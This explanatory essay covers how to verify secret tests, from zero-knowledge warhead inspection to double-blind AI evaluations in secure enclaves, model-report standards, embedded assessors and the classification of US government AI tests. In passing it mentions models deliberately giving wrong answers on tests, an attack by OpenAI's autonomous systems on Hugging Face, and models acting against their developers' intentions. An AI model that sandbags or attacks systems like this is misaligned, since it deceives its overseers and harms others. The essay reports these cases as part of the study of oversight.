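Suppose that N is 1,000 and that at one position a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through. The host preloads 700. At another position, where 650 get through, the host preloads 350. Both detectors end at 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the shape inside. Now suppose the host offers a fake that lets 400 neutrons through at the first position:

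| Preload | Object | Neutrons let through | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Real warhead | 300 | 1,000 |
| 700 | Fake | 400 | 1,100 |
| 600 | Fake | 400 | 1,000 |
| 600 | Real warhead | 300 | 900 |

A cheating host would preload one detector with 700 for the reference and the other with 600 for the fake. But the inspector may swap them and get 900 and 1,100. If the inspector chooses at random between two complete sets of detectors, the fake has a 1 in 2 chance of passing each round and a 1 in 32 chance of passing five.

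### Why the noise has to be secret too

Neutron counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected count. For an expected count of 1,000, that is about 32, so a reading of 1,100 is suspicious but 1,020 is not. Averaging over more detectors makes smaller differences detectable. If a better fake raised every count by 20, the average over 100 detectors would be 20 too high, while chance would typically shift that average by only about 3.

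The noise could also give away the secret. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles, all the variation in the total would come from the 300 neutrons that passed through the warhead. Repeated readings would vary by about 17, the square root of 300, and the inspector could square that to estimate the hidden number. The preload must therefore vary at random in the same way as a real count. The two variances then add up to 700 + 300 = 1,000, whatever the object.

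Glaser and colleagues simulated the inspection of a non-nuclear test object with its tungsten rings replaced by lead ones. They set the alarm so that 5% of genuine items would fail and need retesting. With 60 to 65 detectors, fewer than 1% of the fakes passed. Swapping one metal for another throughout is a fairly crude way to cheat, so these figures do not show how well the method would detect a subtler fake.

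### Experiments, leaks and the reference warhead

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) demonstrated a system that confirmed two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

Fast neutrons are poor at distinguishing isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic weights), so a host might substitute a less useful grade of uranium or plutonium. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) proposed a second measurement with slower neutrons. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed other isotope-sensitive methods and tested one in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017).

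*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes another method, in which the host puts a secret filter in the beam along with the object. Inspectors can work out, at most, the combined contents of the object and filter. If the filter contains one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, they learn nothing useful about the warhead from that total. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports the first complete measuring system of this kind with no digital logic, firmware or programmable part.

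These systems protect the secret only if everything goes right. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a 2015 review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, pointed out that a failed test reveals part of the preload. If the beam never came on, the detector in the example above would read 700, and the inspector could subtract that from 1,000 to get the secret 300. A slight misalignment would show up as edges in the image. Inspectors would also want to see the system reject a fake, but a rejection leaks information too. The reviewers suggested tipping all the detectors into a box before counting, which would hide where each had been.

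The host would probably want to check the detectors in private before releasing them, but the inspector might then suspect tampering. Glaser and Goldston proposed photographing the detectors first and leaving the film undeveloped. Once the host was satisfied, the inspector could develop the film and compare it with the detectors.

A more basic problem is that a match proves only that two objects are the same. Marleau and colleagues noted that if every item a country declared were an empty container, all of them could pass. They saw no alternative to having, at every inspection, a reference warhead that inspectors had other reasons to trust. Taking it from a deployed missile is reasonable, since a country that relies on its missiles is unlikely to arm them with fakes. Princeton University has described a variation in which inspectors measure many warheads, including some that they themselves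 pick from missiles. If at least one is real and all of them match, all are real. Both approaches depend on a judgement about how countries behave, which cannot come from a detector. The 2026 system also needs a trusted reference.

### Both sides of an AI test have secrets

Only the host has a secret in a warhead inspection, but in an outside test of an AI model, the company wants to protect the model and the evaluator wants to protect the questions. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side may need information that the other wants to hide.

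The company's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, since anyone who copies them has the model. The evaluator may need to hide the scoring method as well as the questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which programmed cars to recognise the official emissions test from clues such as steering wheel position. An AI company would not need such clues, because it usually knows when a test is under way and controls the model throughout.

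Evaluators commonly send their questions to a model on the company's servers. The company may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator cannot check. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld their fully private set. Giving the evaluator a copy of the model would keep the questions private but expose the weights. Trask and colleagues knew of no case in which a company had handed over a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

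Hiding the test from the company may make it less effective. After an outside audit in 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the auditors' methods. This is a serious objection for hazardous evaluations, since a clumsy test can make a dangerous model look safe. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could give evaluators more access and information instead of seeing the test, and that independence may be worth some wasted effort. Their reply seems right for general advice about prompting, which a company can give without seeing the questions. Secrecy also keeps the public from judging the evaluator's work, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators.

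### Committing to a hidden test

A cryptographic commitment does the job of the undeveloped film. Before the test, the evaluator puts the questions, the answer key and the scoring rule into one file, adds a long random number r, and publishes

c = H(r, file),

where H is a hash function. Nobody can recover the file from c. If the evaluator later reveals r and the file, anyone can repeat the calculation, and changing even one question would give a different result. The random number prevents guessing. Suppose the evaluator committed only to a danger threshold, a whole number from 0 to 100. Without r, a reader could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

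If the questions are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can open the commitment privately to a cleared reviewer. The evaluator must also say beforehand which commitment belongs to which test. Otherwise it could commit to twenty sets of questions, run them all and open only the one that gave a convenient score.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) uses hashing to let anyone run a hazardous test without seeing the answers. Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An organiser sends the others' questions to each expert, who hashes their own answers to those too. Without seeing any answers, the organiser keeps only the questions on which enough experts' hashes match, and publishes those questions with the hashed answers. A developer can then hash its model's answers and count the matches.

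A hash changes completely if the answer differs by one character, so each question needs a short, exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. The answer also has to be hard to guess, because anyone could solve a yes-or-no question by hashing both words. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function that takes an ordinary processor core about a minute per guess. Trying a list of 10,000 chemicals would then take about a week. But if an AI model could narrow the list to 100 likely candidates, trying them all would take less than two hours, so the protection weakens as models improve. Bricman acknowledges this and argues that a model able to narrow the list that far already has some of the knowledge being tested.

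The method suits only some hazardous evaluations. It requires publishing the questions, which may themselves be dangerous and which a developer could train a model to refuse. It cannot be used to mark long answers about how to carry out an experiment. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read what it is processing. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a hash of all the software it is running. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with the hash of the software they expect. This comparison is of little use unless outsiders can also rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hash.

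Trask and colleagues describe how two organisations can use an enclave for what they call a double-blind evaluation:

1. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud provider. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both check the signed hash before sending anything.
3. The company uploads its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads its questions and analysis code. Each may black out parts of its code.
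4. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved operations, such as basic arithmetic, that cannot send data out of the enclave.
5. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves the run.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reported a small trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. On August 27, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its models in this way. The outside evaluators were AVERI, a nonprofit that works on checking AI systems, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

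| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, which was already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret |
| Questions | Five rows from a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons (used by AVERI) and from the Singapore institute |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| What the evaluator could see of the model | Its full architecture, but not the weights | Neither the weights nor all of the code |

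The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, self-harm and other subjects. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software for both trials.

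Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5% and found that the main burden was legal agreements and code review. In the 2024 trial, the participants were all on the same call and took 28 minutes to agree on the test and run it. Moving the data and running the model took 71 seconds of that time. Agreeing on a test would presumably take much longer if real secrets were involved.

Trask and colleagues disclose several weaknesses in the 2026 pilots. Some of Google's code used proprietary components that the evaluators could not inspect and the program could not check, which AVERI accepted. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the system software, because each build depends on private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude.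 Here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the evaluators had to trust the company from which they were hiding their questions. There is no sign that Google abused this position, and the evaluators were still better protected than if they had sent their questions to its ordinary servers.

The test ran on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. The 2024 report warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves, so the enclave did not verify the scoring. Trask and colleagues give no scores. The pilots are good evidence that two organisations can agree to use this technology with real secrets, but they add nothing to what the public knows about the model's dangers.

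A future version could give the public a result it can check. Marleau and colleagues explain that an ordinary zero-knowledge proof gives only the person who took part reason to be convinced, since anyone else might suspect that the two sides had invented the exchange. An enclave could instead score the answers and sign the score together with hashes of the model and the questions. Anyone who trusted the hardware and its software could check that signature. If the company also ran its public service in an enclave, users could check that they were getting the model the evaluator had tested.

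### Verifying a run and validating a test

Suppose the company that reported a score of 38% on 200 hidden biology questions had used such a system. It could prove that nobody had changed the questions, that the enclave had tested a particular model, and that 76 of the model's answers matched the key. The proof would be equally valid if the key contained errors. If 20 randomly chosen entries were wrong, a model that knew the right answer to 84 of the questions, or 42%, would typically get credit for about 76 of them, and the enclave would correctly sign a score of 38%.

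Poor prompting would not show up either. A stronger prompt or better tools might have raised the score to 60%, but the enclave can only confirm what the testers did. NAAIMES (2026), a network of governments that develops methods for testing advanced AI, gives specific attention to capability elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do, in its guidance for outside evaluators. Bricman adds that his method cannot detect whether a model is withholding information. If a model deliberately gave wrong answers, his method would verify the low score as genuine, and so would an enclave.

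Even a correct key and skilful prompting would not be enough to give the test construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. MLCommons warns developers that doing well on its AILuminate benchmark "does not mean that your model is safe", only that the test found no critical weaknesses. Its experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to assess, so the prompts differ from what real users type.

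The questions in a hazardous evaluation have the same role as the reference warhead, because the proof is only as reliable as its starting point. Warhead inspectors can at least take their reference from a missile that a country relies on for its defence, but evaluators have no comparable source of questions already known to predict an attack.

Someone competent therefore still has to read the questions for mistakes, and under double-blind testing the company's own specialists can't. A cleared reviewer could do it instead and sign a hash of the approved questions. The enclave's report would then show that the model was tested on those questions and no others.

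## Who checks the hazardous evaluations of AI companies today?

AI companies mostly check their own hazardous evaluations, although outsiders write many of the questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined chemical and biological tests that three companies had described in spring 2025. The questions came from sources including the consultancy Deloitte, the research organisation FutureHouse and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. But most specialists can judge the tests only from the company's model report, also called a system card, which usually comes out with the model. Each company decides what its report says about the tests.

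### A checklist for model reports

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, helps readers work out what a model report leaves out. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | One thing the report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Questions and marking | How often human markers agreed with one another |
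| Drawing out the model's abilities | Which safeguards were on during the test |
| Scores | The uncertainty, and how many times the testers ran the test |
| Comparison | How the company recruited the people it compared with the model |
| Conclusions | Any notable disagreement about what the results meant |

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion while describing a poor test.

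The standard also gives a company credit for details it leaves out because they are too dangerous to publish, if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement in the model report. Readers still have to trust the third party, as the public had to trust the SKIPJACK reviewers, but only about one part of the test.

### How three reports compared

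Reed and colleagues graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers graded most tests separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They sent their grades to the companies for comment.

| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
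| o3 | Long written answers about biological risks | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. Across all three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least in part by at least one company, and eight of those were met in full. The companies could therefore have improved a good deal by copying one another.

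No company met the other seven. None of the reports printed an example question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified what result would have disproved its conclusions. Some of these details may be too dangerous to publish, but a company can usually say what result would change its mind without teaching anyone about weapons.

Three cases show how much a missing detail can matter. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

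OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested that o3 was no more capable than o1. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI wrote its report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But OpenAI didn't warn readers that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

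Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether the questions required facts or planning, or how detailed an answer had to be. With so few questions, a score near 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 17 percentage points on either side.

The comparison has limits. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before the standard existed. The researchers also chose unusually open companies, so the results probably overstate how much the whole industry disclosed. STREAM also covers only benchmarks, which by Epoch AI's count made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Epoch AI found that companies gave too little information about their other tests for readers to interpret the results.

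These scores don't apply to the 2026 reports, which describe different models and often different tests. Some companies now also publish other kinds of document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a long argument about whether the company's models are safe, a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and a section on what the company redacts. It makes Anthropic clearly more open about its reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the company now reports its individual biology tests any better than it did in 2025.

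### Three audiences

STREAM mainly concerns what the public should see. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers for biological tests also cover specialists and the companies' own security staff:

| Audience | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general method, an example task, which models the testers used, the background of any human participants, the main findings and the study's limitations |
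| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers | Detailed threat models, methods and interpretation, and a general account of how testers enhanced the model |
| The developer and others directly responsible for preventing harm | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private question sets |

The Forum suggests that a company could share information about a weakness more widely once it has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Some of the experts it consulted also thought companies should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. This is sensible because companies have the most reason to exaggerate reassuring claims, and the evidence for those claims is usually less useful to an attacker.

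STREAM calls for a detailed public account of elicitation, whereas the Forum's tiers restrict even a general account to trusted networks, though the Forum notes that many experts favoured publishing one. A company that followed the Forum's advice would therefore fall short of STREAM unless a third party vouched for the missing details.

But both recommend publishing an example question, redacted if necessary. The Forum's advice is deliberately cautious, so the danger of publishing an example probably doesn't explain why none of the three reports in 2025 included one.

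### SecureBio's rules for outside testing

SecureBio also assesses models for companies before release, and it publishes the rules it follows. The rules build on AEF-1, a standard SecureBio developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum.

SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what someone could do after getting around the safeguards. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its report. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test and sometimes takes no money. It discloses which, and never accepts payment that depends on the results.

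The rules on redaction treat trade secrets and dangerous information separately. A developer sees the report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but cannot remove a result just because it is unfavourable. SecureBio decides what is too dangerous to publish, using an existing list of hazardous topics or advice from academics, civil society and governments. This stops a company from hiding an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. SecureBio also states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

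To detect leaks, SecureBio shares some of its questions with no one. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the unshared ones, its developer may have trained it on the test. Developers get only summary scores on SecureBio's private tests, not the answers. As in double-blind testing, this secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also prevents developers' own biologists from checking the answer key.

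SecureBio is bound by these rules only because it has promised to follow them. Readers can still compare each report with that promise, which was not possible with most secret reviews.

### Assessors inside the companies

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The GPT-5 tests included cyberattacks and whether the model could plan practical laboratory work. But many outside tests in the industry took place shortly before release, on a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company's own staff may use a dangerous model for months before the public can. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says the problem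 arose much earlier in development than when outsiders used to test.

The attack increased the pressure on the companies to accept embedded assessors. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to "employee-like access" for outsiders, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Anthropic began hosting outside evaluators in October with six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the company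 they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations with narrower tasks. Apollo is investigating whether models work against their developers' intentions. METR is examining bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

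Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in unusual detail, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
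| What the company may block | No veto over reports | Information from conversations with staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | All results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| What the assessor may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on the missing information | How redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

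OpenAI can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time for it to fix a problem before the public hears of it. This is normal practice for software flaws because an attacker could exploit them in the meantime. That reason doesn't apply to a finding about poor management, so the delay is harder to justify.

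The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction on Transluce, because those models may be more capable than any model on sale. But a safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redaction to this committee. Transluce could therefore warn people with authority over the company about an internal model, but it could not publish the warning.

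The rule about conversations could also keep readers from learning about disagreements inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something. But if an employee told Apollo about a disagreement like Woodruff's at Livermore, and no document recorded it, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm an unspecified statement.

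Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the company chose credible assessors but has not kept Altman's promise.

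None of the four OpenAI assignments is about chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic works with SecureBio, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. Government testers provide another outside check, although the US now classifies some of their work. So far, the new arrangements have strengthened outside checks on whether models misbehave more than checks on the biology tests.

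### What METR learned from seeing more

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic allow a rough comparison between what an outsider could conclude from public documents and what a reviewer concluded after seeing more. The reviews cover misbehaving models and automated research, not weapons, but the problem of checking a secret claim is the same.

In May, METR (2026) found that a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed.

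In October, three reviewers from METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

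This review was fairly brief and took place before the embedded arrangement began. The only internal material the reviewers read was Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions. This is only one case, but it shows that withholding material can weaken a safety claim as well as protect a secret, and that a company can allow a reviewer to say so.

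METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was based on much deeper access. It estimates that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the gain to AI's help with research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some of the missing items were hard to describe without revealing them.

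Earlier redactions had mattered less. After METR evaluated GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave a similar assurance and marked any exceptions in the text.

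Deeper access probably explains part of the difference. An evaluator who only tests a model learns few secrets, but one who sees how a company does its research will base conclusions on information that competitors want. The subject also matters, because the speed of a company's research is unusually valuable information. Better access can make a review more reliable but also harder for anyone else to check.

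A companion study, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

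The public sentence was accurate as a best estimate, but it would have been just as accurate if the figure had been 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version gave readers no numbers from which to reach that second conclusion.

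### Trusting the reviewers a company lets in

Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding evidence. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information protects trade secrets, and it also serves safety if faster progress by rivals is dangerous. Both reasons are compatible with showing the evidence to a second reviewer who is discreet and has no ties to a competitor.

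Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks secrecy also helps Anthropic's image. When Anthropic made claims about a system's ability to find security flaws, she pointed out that the company gave no false alarm rate and no comparison with existing tools. In her view, withholding the system stopped experts from checking the claims, yet Anthropic could present it as a public service.

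Embedded assessors are meant to answer this criticism, but the company chooses them. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its regulator's staff to leave. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

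METR's record is some evidence of its independence. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, its monitoring in October and its account of a threshold in November, which a reviewer anxious to please would probably not have done. The record is less informative about slower pressures. Even an evaluator that takes no money needs access to do its work, much as JASON needed contracts, and the company can decline to renew that access. Published criticism also can't show which criticisms a reviewer chose to omit.

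The right to describe what is missing eases this problem. Apollo calls it "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. In November, it let readers of METR's study see that they were taking most of the strongest evidence on trust, which undisclosed cuts would have hidden. But describing the cuts doesn't let anyone redo the analysis. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might well have weighed it differently. EconoTimes reported that when METR's team moved in, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

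## What happens when a government classifies its AI tests?

Governments employ some of the people best able to judge whether an AI model could break into a computer network. They can also classify their tests, and then even the company that built the model may not learn how it performed. The US government chose to classify such tests on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

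### Who sets the standard, and who applies it

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three officials 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" to measure what advanced models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. The officials were the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Defense Secretary), acting through the director of the NSA; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, which helps protect civilian networks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not cover biological or chemical tests.

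The next sentence says "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", after consulting the White House's National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. Read literally, this means the NSA's director sets the threshold, because the sentence before it is about the threshold. The order doesn't name anyone to decide whether a particular model meets it, and developers may simply "engage the Federal Government" to find out.

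Informed readers disagree about what that sentence means. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd took it to mean that the director decides when to share the assessments.

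A developer with a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The public may wait longer, because the partners get the model first.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to require a licence. Companies may still feel they have little choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It also warns that a voluntary system could miss dangers if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short.

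### The unpublished framework

The order also called for a voluntary framework, a document explaining how developers and the government would work together. The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so many observers expected to be able to read the document. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

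The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). They did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that, a month later, companies were essentially relying on memory.

Outsiders know some of the framework's contents because people briefed on the meetings described them to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. During the review, the company would restrict its employees' access to the model, and detailed logs would be kept of who used it. Various officials would take part in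 the review, so the NSA may have less control than the Federation of American Scientists fears.

Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models that were nearly ready for release. A model at that stage is more likely to match what customers will get, but testing it then is too late to catch dangers from the company's own use of it. Embedded assessors are supposed to notice those dangers earlier.

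### The testing centre stops publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, already tested AI models for the government and published some of its findings. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the order. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They acted amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

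Despite the pause, the centre and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to the Commerce Secretary about reports that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told the centre to study this in its AI plan. Such findings would be little use to a hacker or bioterrorist, so fear of misuse can't explain everything the centre has stopped publishing.

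The centre was also losing its leaders. One director lasted four days in April, and his successor resigned in July. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior staff would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST.

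By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but the centre publishes so little that outsiders would have trouble noticing.

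### Thirty records, all withheld

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of government power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Protect Democracy (2026) proposed a court order requiring the agencies to hand over, by September 30, everything they could not lawfully withhold, with an index justifying each omission.

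In a report filed jointly with the government on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the documents identifying the trusted partners, the records showing the legal authority for the arrangement, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month.

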